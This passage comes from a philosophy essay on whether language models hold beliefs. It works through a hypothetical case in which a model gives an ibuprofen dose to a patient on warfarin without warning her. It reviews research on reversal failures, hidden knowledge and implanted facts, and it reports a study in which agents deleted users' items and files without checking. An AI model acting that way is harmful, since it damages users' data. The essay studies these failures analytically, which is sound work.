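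Tests that use real facts are hard to interpret because the training data may contain the combined answer. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The researchers wrote 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 sets, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts. The models recalled each of these facts almost perfectly. They usually answered the two-step question correctly when they could reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they could not.

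Balesni and colleagues considered whether the two facts were stored in the wrong layers. A model has to look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than her birthplace, or the first result comes too late to be used. If that were the only obstacle, about half the answers should still have been right, because about half the pairs of facts would be in the correct order by chance. Forcing Llama to store the facts in the right layers did not help, nor did training it to represent the wife's name internally.

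The Russ example adds to the case against defining tacit beliefs as those that can be quickly derived from stored ones. The answer, Showing, is only one step from the stored facts. A person who had learned both facts would take that step easily, but the model could take it only in writing. It had stored beliefs about Russ and Hay, if it had beliefs at all, but only a disposition to form the belief about where Russ's wife was born.

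The results do not suggest that a model would fail in the same way on the warfarin case. The models could combine two invented facts without writing out the steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, they could name the creator of his favourite language. In the warfarin case, the model would have learned the link between warfarin and ibuprofen in ordinary training, and the prompt says that the patient takes warfarin. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models can sometimes draw more varied conclusions from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through further training.

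In a later experiment, reported in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of a small model as it failed to answer some two-step questions. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts about symbols. The training data contained all the individual facts, but only some of them also appeared in two-step combinations. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other combinations during training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model never learned to answer them, however long the training lasted.

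The model completed the first step, but its later layers failed at the second. By layer 5, it had worked out the intermediate symbol, the equivalent of Hay. Zhang and colleagues replaced its activations there with activations for the same symbol from an unrelated question, and once the model had learned to generalise, it usually still gave the right final answer. So it represented the symbol in much the same way wherever it came up. For single facts, the answer was already in place by layer 5, so the later layers had learned only to pass it on, not to look up a further fact about a symbol they received. When the researchers trained those layers on single facts presented as internal activations, performance improved greatly, although the model had seen no new two-step examples.

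This model had the second fact in its weights and the symbol that fact was about in its activations, but could not combine them. For a representationalist, that makes the stored fact look partly subdoxastic, because the model could use it to answer a direct question but not to draw a simple inference that required it.

Such failures can occur even when every fact is in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The best models, which had 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens of text, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Today's leading models are much larger, so these figures do not apply to them. The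 spider example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a larger model can take at least some such steps without writing them out.

### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

Some failures involve a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot complete "B is …". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

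We would say without hesitation that a person who had learned the sentence about Daphne Barrington believed that the director of the film was Daphne Barrington. This hardly seems to be a separate belief from the one the person learned. But the model could not give her name even when the prompt described her, so, judged by what it could produce, it lacked even a ready disposition to form the belief.

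A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. "Warfarin is a blood thinner" does not imply that every blood thinner is warfarin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the original fact supports it. The danger of combining two drugs is a clear case of a valid reversal, since "ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin" and "warfarin is dangerous with ibuprofen" state the same fact. A model that learned of the interaction only from articles about warfarin might still recall the danger when asked about warfarin but not when asked about ibuprofen. This is less likely to explain the missing warning, because the patient's message names both drugs.

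Changes in training can reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, instead examined training that hides words in a sentence and has the model fill them in. With ordinary training, models scored near 0% on reversed facts. With hidden words, a small model whose attention runs in both directions scored 86.4% on invented celebrities, and a standard one-way model scored 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the training never required them to fill in the celebrity's name.

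Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models that succeeded behaved as if they had stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, rather than as one fact they could use in either direction. The models' activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. In the one-way model, a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. These results do not rule out a more complicated link between the two directions, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge.

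Schwitzgebel complains that nobody could test which of a person's beliefs are core and which are tacit. Researchers can at least begin to test this in a language model. If the model has separate entries for the two directions of a fact, it does not derive a correct answer to the reversed question from the original fact. The reversed belief, if it is one, is then stored, even though it looked like an ideal candidate for a tacit belief.

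### Answers that a model recognises but rarely gives

A model can also hold information about a fact and almost never state it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. They generated 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then measured how well a model could rank the candidates:

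K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the incorrect one) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

They calculated K from the model's outputs, using the probability that it generates each answer or that it calls the answer true. They also calculated K from a probe that read the model's activations after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe gave a higher K for every model and every kind of question, with an average relative increase of 40%.

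One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the correct answer "Volvo Buses" almost none. The probe still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four incorrect ones, so K was 1. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the candidates perfectly even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

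Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. The result is good evidence that the weights contain something about these facts that the model's answers do not show. But it does not pass the test of presence, because the probe read the activations only after the researchers had supplied the correct answer. Similarly, you might recognise a name that you could not have recalled. The activations after the question alone might contain nothing about Volvo Buses.

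The study also provides little evidence about consequences, because it left out related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also treats Paris as a city in France. It does show that a model can fail to give an answer even when it does not have to infer that answer. A missing warning might therefore mean that the model could not retrieve the interaction between the drugs, even though its weights contained it.

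*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) later found the same gap in much stronger models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only their answers. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction, without the passage. The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they did not know roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models specially trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not encoded.

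That difference supports the view that reasoning often helps a model recall a fact, not only infer one. The model could also supply a few facts after reasoning that the test did not find encoded. These are closer to dispositions to believe, although the test may have missed some that were encoded.

Models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. So the model that could not name the director might still have picked Daphne Barrington from a list. That choice would not show whether the model had a stored belief about the director or formed one on seeing the options.

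Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. The warning about taking warfarin with ibuprofen is so common that it would be surprising if a strong model failed to recall it. A failure of recall would more easily explain a missing warning about an obscure pair of drugs.

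### Whether recomputing an answer rules out stored belief

One might object that these tests hold models to a stricter standard than people. Frise points out that human memory also keeps fragments and rebuilds what we recall. If Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street even though her mind reconstructs the address each time, we cannot conclude that a model lacked the belief just because it recomputes its answer.

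The objection is right that the model recomputes its answer, so the test of presence should not require a finished sentence in the weights. Training on medical text changed the model's weights so that it now says the two drugs are dangerous together. If it says so in many contexts, and if altering the relevant part of its weights would remove that answer and leave most others alone, we have as much reason to credit it with a stored belief about the drugs as we have to credit Inga with one about the museum, since both learned the fact and depend on what that learning left behind.

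But the model never learned that the patient herself was at risk, and it may never have combined the fact about the drugs with her message. Like the pharmacist who had not made the connection, the model could recall both and still have only a disposition to believe that she was at risk.

Research on animals offers a partial parallel. *Latent learning* (2025) describes experiments in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things that were useless to them at the time but might be useful later. It attributes this to memory of particular episodes, which lets an animal return to an experience and use it for a new purpose. The context window gives a model something similar, since the patient's message remains available for questions asked after she wrote it. An animal or model that draws a new conclusion from an old experience had stored the experience but did not already believe the conclusion.

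In one respect, a model's memory of a conversation is less reconstructed than a person's. A leading question can alter a witness's memory. The patient's follow-up question can also mislead the model about her first message, but it cannot alter the activations the model computed for that message. If researchers find in those activations the conclusion that she may bleed, they can be sure that the follow-up question did not produce it.

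## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The tests for stored belief depend on what a model had computed before the patient's second question. For dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel, whether the model believed she was at risk depends only on how it is disposed to act and react. In their view, the test results can help predict what the model would do but cannot by themselves show whether it had that belief.

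### The dispositional stereotype

Some properties consist of many dispositions. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to minor provocations, cool off slowly after a fight, and get frustrated quickly when thwarted. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. A stereotype, in his sense, is the set of properties people are apt to associate with something. People associate stripes and four legs with tigers, for example, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. On his account, to believe P is to match the stereotype for believing P closely enough and in the right respects.

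Schwitzgebel quotes an early example from Gilbert Ryle. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will say so without hesitation and object when others deny it. She will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. Schwitzgebel divides these dispositions into behavioural ones (such as speaking and skating), phenomenal ones (such as feeling dread) and cognitive ones (such as drawing conclusions). The model in the warfarin case failed to warn anyone, as Ryle's skater would, but on Schwitzgebel's account no single disposition is necessary for a belief.

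The skater is wary only if she wants to stay dry. This dependence on desires was a serious problem for philosophers who hoped to replace all talk of minds with talk of behaviour. Schwitzgebel wants only to say when a person has a particular belief, and he allows his account to mention her other beliefs and desires.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. A creature with the same dispositions and a completely different brain would be equally extraverted.

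### In-between cases

Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she would withdraw her claim if she thought of that word. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he does smoke it.

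Neither woman is simply unsure. Geraldine is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, so a single degree of confidence such as 0.6 cannot describe her state. Schwitzgebel recommends describing her dispositions and when she shows them. He thinks that once we have done that, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Schwitzgebel (2025) criticises a strict form of representationalism on which a representation is normally either present in the mind or absent. That view leaves little room for cases like hers.

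Some mismatches are so common that they hardly puzzle anyone. A person may answer "P? Yes or no?" correctly but fail to act on P without a cue, or to produce P in answer to a more open question. Schwitzgebel gives the example of his own memory for the last names of many people he knew in college. The warfarin case fits this pattern.

How we should describe such a case depends partly on the purpose of the description. In a debate about Spanish grammar, it is reasonable to say that Ellen believes all nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but saying so would be misleading if we wanted to predict her mistakes in conversation. Similarly, someone wondering whether the model could pass a pharmacology exam might fairly say that it believes the patient is at risk, but a hospital deciding whether patients should use the model unsupervised should not say so without qualification.

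### Why inner architecture is only evidence

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls his theory a form of superficialism, the view that surface facts entirely determine what someone believes. He counts behaviour and conscious experience as surface facts, including what a person would do and feel in situations that never arise. He excludes brain states and the low-level workings of the mind.

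He supports this with two imagined cases. In the first, which is much like the case of Rudolfo, an alien whose mind is as different from ours as possible recoils in horror from plaid dungarees. Most of us would say that it believes they are hideous. In the second, a creature has a mind built as much like ours as possible, but it has no tendency to avoid the dungarees, judge people who wear them, or agree that they are ugly, and nothing unusual is preventing these reactions. Most of us would say that it does not believe they are hideous.

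Schwitzgebel also asks why we care what people believe. You want to know what your friend thinks of plaid dungarees, for example, so that you can choose her a birthday present and guess what she privately thinks of your boyfriend's outfit. Suppose we used "belief" only for people with one kind of architecture and invented a second word for people who were built differently but thought, felt and acted the same way. We would want a third word for what the two groups had in common, and it would be the most useful of the three for most purposes.

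On this view, what a probe detects can be evidence about a belief but is never part of the belief. If researchers found a representation of the bleeding risk, it might help them predict what the model would do in thousands of untested situations. But if the model didn't treat the patient as being at risk in any of them, it would not believe that she was, however clearly the probe could read the representation. Schwitzgebel describes representationalists as committed to a view of how the mind stores contents but largely neutral about how far those contents guide behaviour, while dispositionalists are committed to belief guiding behaviour but neutral about how the mind is built.

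Schwitzgebel (2016), in *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers ever found the very structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. He later compared belief to personality and said that discovering the mechanism behind extraversion would not change what extraversion is, which suggests that he became less willing to let science overturn his theory. The later position is more consistent, because if we care about beliefs for the patterns they involve, finding the cause of a pattern is no reason to call that cause the belief.

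### Theories that start from action

Some dispositionalists define belief without reference to conscious experience. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this view narrow dispositionalism and discuss versions by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus. For Stalnaker, to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. Marcus holds that you believe something if, given your desires, needs and circumstances, you are disposed to act as if it were so.

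On these definitions, how much the model's silence shows about its beliefs depends on its desires, or whatever plays that role in a model. If the desire is to keep the patient safe, giving the dose without a warning makes sense only if she is not at risk, so the model acted as if she were safe. If the desire is only to answer her question in as few words as possible, doing so makes sense whether or not she is at risk. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, so neither can be determined before the other.

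Interpretationists also ascribe beliefs and desires together. Donald Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this idea to Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are software agents run by a language model. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Little would connect these conversations if the agent did not have that goal.

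In the warfarin case, an interpreter would look at how the model answers other questions about doses. If it regularly tells people not to drink alcohol or take a pill on an empty stomach, a desire to be brief does not explain why it left out a more serious warning. The better interpretation would be that it did not believe she was at risk. If it never adds warnings to such answers, a desire to be brief becomes a more plausible explanation.

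Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable theory of these two kinds implies that agents like those in Smallville have beliefs. Those agents keep written records of what they observe and plan, which an ordinary chatbot may not, but many of the theories imply that even simpler systems have beliefs.

Schwitzgebel's own theory is more demanding because it includes phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. A system with no conscious experience lacks all of these, so it is at best an in-between case of belief, even if it warns every patient who takes warfarin. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that most theories do not require belief to involve experience. They argue that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

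### Five conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel avoids this dispute by using the term "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. He gives five conditions under which a language model would have a belief* that P, and says they could be refined or extended. In the table, P is the proposition that ibuprofen could make this patient bleed.

| Condition | Does the model in the warfarin case meet it? |
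|---|---|
| It would consistently state P, or something equivalent, when directly asked | Yes, if it explains the risk reliably |
| It would frequently state P when P is relevant to something else it is writing | Not on this occasion |
| It would rarely deny P, claim not to know it, or deny what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs* | Unclear, because giving a dose suggests that she can safely take it |
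| When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the truth of what it is about to write, it commonly states Q or enters a state that makes it easier to state Q later | Unclear, because it did not say that she should ask a pharmacist first, but might be more ready to say so |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes up | Unknown without more tests, since the model's answers may vary between prompts |

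The second condition requires the model to state P frequently, not every time, so a single omission is not enough to fail it, even though this is the condition the model most obviously seems to fail. Researchers would need to know how often the model mentions the risk when patients on warfarin ask about doses, travel or headaches.

The third condition may be a bigger problem. If a pharmacist told a customer on warfarin how much ibuprofen to take, the customer would conclude that ibuprofen was safe for her. If the model's answer implies the same thing, it comes close to denying something that follows from P. One could reply that the patient asked only about the usual dose and the model stated it correctly, but that would be more convincing if she had asked what the packet says, not what dose she should take.

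The fourth condition allows for an internal state, defined by its effect on what the model later writes. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues built can detect states of this kind. If a representation of "bleeding" were active as the model gave the dose, that would be some evidence that the model met this condition. The evidence would be stronger if removing the representation also made a later warning less likely.

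The same model could meet all five conditions for the general claim that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and still not believe* that this patient is in danger.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first said iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that language models at the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they did well on widely known facts, like Paris being the capital of France. Much stronger models have appeared since, so his judgment may be out of date.

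He gives no exact threshold and says that an ascription of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. For example, a nurse may want to know whether a robot assistant "knows" where the pills are. The useful answer is yes if the robot will go straight to the drawer and no if it will have to search the room.

What matters most to the patient is whether the model takes the risk into account when advising her, more than whether it can explain the risk. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) argues for focusing on what people do. On this approach, someone who fully believes that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid must also act accordingly, whereas an intellectualist holds that endorsing a proposition is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Similarly, under the pragmatic approach, a model that can only explain the risk when asked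 would not fully meet the standard for believing* that the patient is in danger.

### When silence is excused

A disposition has its usual effects only if nothing prevents them. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge but not offer any to a guest, because he is stingy or because a gunman has told him not to. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused, meaning that they do not count against the belief. Physical incapacity is one of the clearest excuses. If a paralysed woman is terrified that the ice will break but cannot call out to the skaters, we would still say she believes the ice is thin. If she could speak and felt certain that the ice was thin, but inexplicably had no inclination to say so or act on it, it would be much less clear what she believed.

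Distraction, ignorance of related matters and poor reasoning are weaker excuses. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate excused failures from unexcused ones, but he thinks it matters how widely the person departs from the stereotype and how important the affected situations are. Joe's departure is narrow, because he will behave like anyone else with beer in the fridge once the gunman leaves.

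A chatbot would have an excuse much like paralysis if its operator allowed it to output only a number, or if a separate filter deleted its warnings before the patient saw them. An instruction to be brief is a weaker excuse, because "ask your pharmacist first" is only four words long. If there was no filter or restrictive instruction and the model answered the question without a warning, the omission looks more like a failure to connect the relevant facts, which counts against the model having the belief.

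Researchers could test a proposed excuse by removing the obstacle and changing nothing else. If the model usually warned the patient once the instruction to be brief was removed, that instruction would explain why it had left out the warning. If it still gave no warning, researchers would need another explanation.

They could also look for other signs of the belief, ones that the obstacle does not block. If the model had to reply with the name of one painkiller, it could still avoid naming ibuprofen. If the patient wrote the next day that her gums were bleeding, it could suggest the ibuprofen as a possible cause. These signs matter especially for a model. We say the paralysed woman believes the ice is thin partly because she is afraid, but a model may have no experiences at all. If it also showed no other sign of the belief, there would be little reason to say that it had the belief but was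 prevented from expressing it.

Suppose that developers rewarded short, confident answers until the model stopped adding warnings. This training might excuse its silence about the bleeding, as stinginess excuses Joe. But it would not explain why the model told a patient on warfarin how much ibuprofen to take. A reticent pharmacist who believed that a customer was in danger might not tell her why, but he would be reluctant to sell her the tablets.

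As described, the warfarin case includes no instruction or filter that would excuse the omission. The model's readiness to explain the risk counts in favour of the belief*, but its answer about the dose counts against it. The case is best classed as in-between unless tests on similar questions show that the omission is unusual.

### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Stewart Slocum and colleagues come close to measuring a dispositional profile in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They implanted facts in language models and tested how deeply the models believed them. They checked whether a model used an implanted fact in related contexts, such as rough numerical estimates that depended on it only indirectly, and whether the model kept to the fact when it scrutinised its own answers or when someone challenged it directly. They also used probes to see whether the model represented the fact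 in the same way as things it genuinely knew.

Prompting a model with a fact did not implant it deeply, and neither did editing the model's internal workings directly. Training the model further on documents that a language model had written as if the fact were true often worked much better. Many facts implanted this way behaved much like genuine knowledge. But facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and the probes could distinguish them from what the model really knew.

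The first two kinds of test fit Schwitzgebel's conditions well because they measure whether a model uses a fact when it is relevant and how stable its answers are. A superficialist would treat the probe results only as evidence of how the model might behave in other situations. Comparing implanted facts with genuine knowledge also avoids the need to decide exactly how many dispositions a belief requires.

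But how much a profile reveals depends on which situations researchers test. A model could use a fact in estimates and defend it in an argument, yet fail to mention it to someone whose safety depended on it. A study closer to the warfarin case would implant a made-up interaction between two drugs and count how often the model warned patients who asked only about a dose.

### Whether dispositions can explain behaviour

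Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that dispositions cannot cause behaviour as beliefs do. Fragility alone does not break a glass; something also has to hit it. A disposition to act, they say, also needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that no kind of brain state corresponds to each belief, which leaves representations as the natural candidates. Reasoning also seems to require beliefs to be causes, since believing P and that P implies Q can cause a person to believe Q.

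Schwitzgebel replies that explanations with "because" do not always name a cause of this kind. A glass can break because it was fragile, and the slope of a curve can increase because its equation is exponential.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists also have trouble explaining what causes behavior. If Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, a strict representationalist has to say exactly which of her many possible representations of the beer caused her to do it. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no such fact, just as no single sentence states the precise cause of the First World War.

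Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker for language models, because researchers can change one representation and observe the effect, as they did when they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude. Such experiments may eventually show which representation leads a model to warn about bleeding. He could accept that result and still say the belief is the whole pattern of dispositions that the representation helps produce.

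Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would object that if representations explain the important facts about belief, then beliefs are representations. They point to facts about belief that are hard to predict from dispositions alone. In a classic experiment, people did a boring task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell others that it was fun. Those paid $1 later reported liking the task more than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, but $1 did not, so the people who got $1 avoided thinking badly of themselves by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Listing their dispositions before and after would describe this change but not explain it.

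Schwitzgebel does not object to studying the mechanisms behind such changes. He says that what psychologists learn about them applies to humans, or perhaps to mammals, and that a general account of belief should not exclude aliens or AI systems because they work differently. This is a good reply to the claim that human psychology determines what belief is. But on this view, researchers may still have to study internal mechanisms to explain why a particular person or model comes to believe something.

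### Storage, access and what people want

Representationalists can also explain in-between cases. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, discuss Schwitzgebel's example of someone who gradually forgets that an old friend is called Konstantin. After twenty years, he can't easily recall the name but can still pick it out of a list. They say he still has the name stored but has more trouble retrieving it. Other cases may involve contradictory beliefs, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the mind can store separately. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel.

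In the warfarin case, the model might have represented that the patient was at risk but failed to retrieve that information when giving the dose, or it might never have drawn the conclusion. If both led to exactly the same dispositions, Schwitzgebel would say the model believed the same thing in both cases. Developers would still want to know which had happened, because the two problems need different fixes. However, the two faults would probably lead to different behaviour in at least some situations, so a complete profile of the model's dispositions should usually show which one had occurred.

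Moore and Botterill mainly object that a person's actions depend on everything else in her mind, including what she wants. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates drank. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. might go back to sleep or jump out of bed to catch a train. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena rarely leads anyone to do anything. They conclude that beliefs have no dispositional stereotypes. On their view, a belief is information, and how a person uses it depends on her situation and her other mental states.

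Schwitzgebel can reply that a stereotype includes more than typical behaviour. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts even this unusual disposition as part of the belief. Moore and Botterill answer that a full list of such dispositions would be hopelessly complicated. Schwitzgebel agrees that nobody could finish the list, but thinks our ordinary understanding of people lets us extend it when we need to.

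Their objection still has force, because we seem to extend the list by starting from the belief's content. If we know that someone thinks it is 6.30 and wants to catch a train, we can predict that she will jump out of bed. This suggests that a belief's content explains its dispositions. A dispositionalist could say that understanding the content just is knowing how to extend the list, but would then have to explain how we extend it for beliefs we have never encountered.

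The objection also affects how much researchers can infer from the missing warning. A model trying to protect the patient would have a reason to warn her, but a model writing dialogue for a careless doctor in a novel would not, even if both represented the same risk. Moore and Botterill say that defining beliefs by their effects is like defining a distance by how long it takes to travel. They allow that a light-year works as a unit of distance, but only because light has a standard speed. Similarly, researchers can learn more from a model's advice if they keep its weights and instructions fixed, so that its aims are less likely to vary.

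### An encoding that drives behaviour

A superficial theory takes account of any representation inside the model that affects what the model would do, because such a representation affects the model's dispositions. If information about the bleeding risk lowered the dose that the model suggested without the model mentioning it, the lower dose would be part of its dispositional profile. Even a representation with no effect under the current instructions would matter if it would lead to a warning under others. The theory leaves out only representations that would make no difference in any situation, and few people would call those beliefs.

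A harder problem is that very different mechanisms could produce the same dispositions. Schwitzgebel points out that for a behaviourist, even a figure made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer, although no such figure is physically possible. A more realistic example is a model that answers questions about warfarin through thousands of separate associations, with no single representation of the danger. If it answered well in every situation, including ones its developers had not anticipated, it could meet the conditions for belief*, but a representationalist might deny that it had the belief.

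A model that relied on separate associations would probably fail in situations that none of them covered. If researchers instead found one representation of the danger that influenced many kinds of answer, a dispositionalist would have good reason to expect sensible behaviour in untested situations.

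## One model, different dispositions under different prompts

The same model can behave very differently from one prompt to the next, which makes its dispositions hard to summarise. Two sets of experiments seem to conflict on this. In one, models that could recognise a danger when asked about it usually went on to cause it. In the other, a single number predicted a capable model's answers to 16 different prompts.

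### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine language models as agents that used software tools to carry out tasks for a user. Another language model simulated the tools. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent deleted "Test for Math Exam" and "Test Project Presentation", both still in progress, without checking that the user meant those.

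Tang and colleagues built three tests from 328 records of agents taking risky actions. In the knowledge test, the model under test read a language model's summary of the situation and what the agent had done, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. It then said whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it read the full record, with every command and response, and again said whether there was a risk. In the execution test, it took over the task just before the risky action. A language model graded the result for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

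In the knowledge test for the warfarin case, the model would be asked whether it is risky to give someone on warfarin a dose of ibuprofen without a warning. In the identification test, it would be shown the whole conversation and asked whether anything in it was risky. In the execution test, it would be given only the patient's message.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions |
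|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | not reported |
| Average of all nine | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% | |

The knowledge scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because every record contained a risk. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on both the knowledge test and the identification test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, tied for the best knowledge score and beat GPT-4 by almost 25 points on identification. A readiness to say "yes" would explain these results better than a superior understanding of risk. The summaries also made the risks easier to spot. A description of the agent deleting files "without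 verifying their importance" already points out the mistake, whereas an agent doing the task has to notice for itself that it should check.

The execution scores probably make the models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues chose scenarios in which agents had already acted riskily. Before that selection, their automatic grader found risky actions in 524 of 934 runs, so agents avoided them in about 44%. A language model did the grading, although the researchers filtered the records by hand. The nine models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Within the sample, though, the gap between identification and execution was no smaller for more capable models.

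The gap between those two tests is the most useful result because the full records, unlike the summaries, did not point out the mistake. The tests still differed in another way, since the model saw a risky action that had already happened in the identification test but had to foresee one in the execution test. The study supports the claim that models can often recognise a risk when asked and still fail to act on it when not asked, but it does not support a precise figure for how often this happens.

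### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether an observer could predict a model's answers by supposing that it has a single degree of belief. In their medical experiment, nine models read the profiles of real patients, with details such as age, diabetes and blood pressure. Sixteen prompts then asked about chronic kidney disease in different ways. Three asked how likely it was, and one asked whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under a stated rule. For example, a prompt might tell the model to:

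- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%;
- take a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, if it is worth taking;
- decide about screening on the assumption that missing a case is nine times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

To maximize its expected result, a model should say "yes" to all three when it assigns a probability above 10%. Smolin and Wilder ran similar prompts on the party game Werewolf, where the model judged whether a player was a werewolf, and on social science experiments, where it predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. They used 500 cases in each of the three domains.

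Let z, a number between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The number β_j sets how sharply the answer depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j / β_j. Suppose this tipping point is at z = 0.10 and β_j is 2. The model would then say yes 18% of the time when its degree of belief was 0.05, 50% of the time at 0.10, and 84% of the time at 0.20.

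Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, the theory would be empty, because a single number could encode any behaviour. Wilder makes the same point about belief in general in a blog post, arguing that you can make sense of anything an agent does if you credit it with bizarre enough beliefs and preferences.

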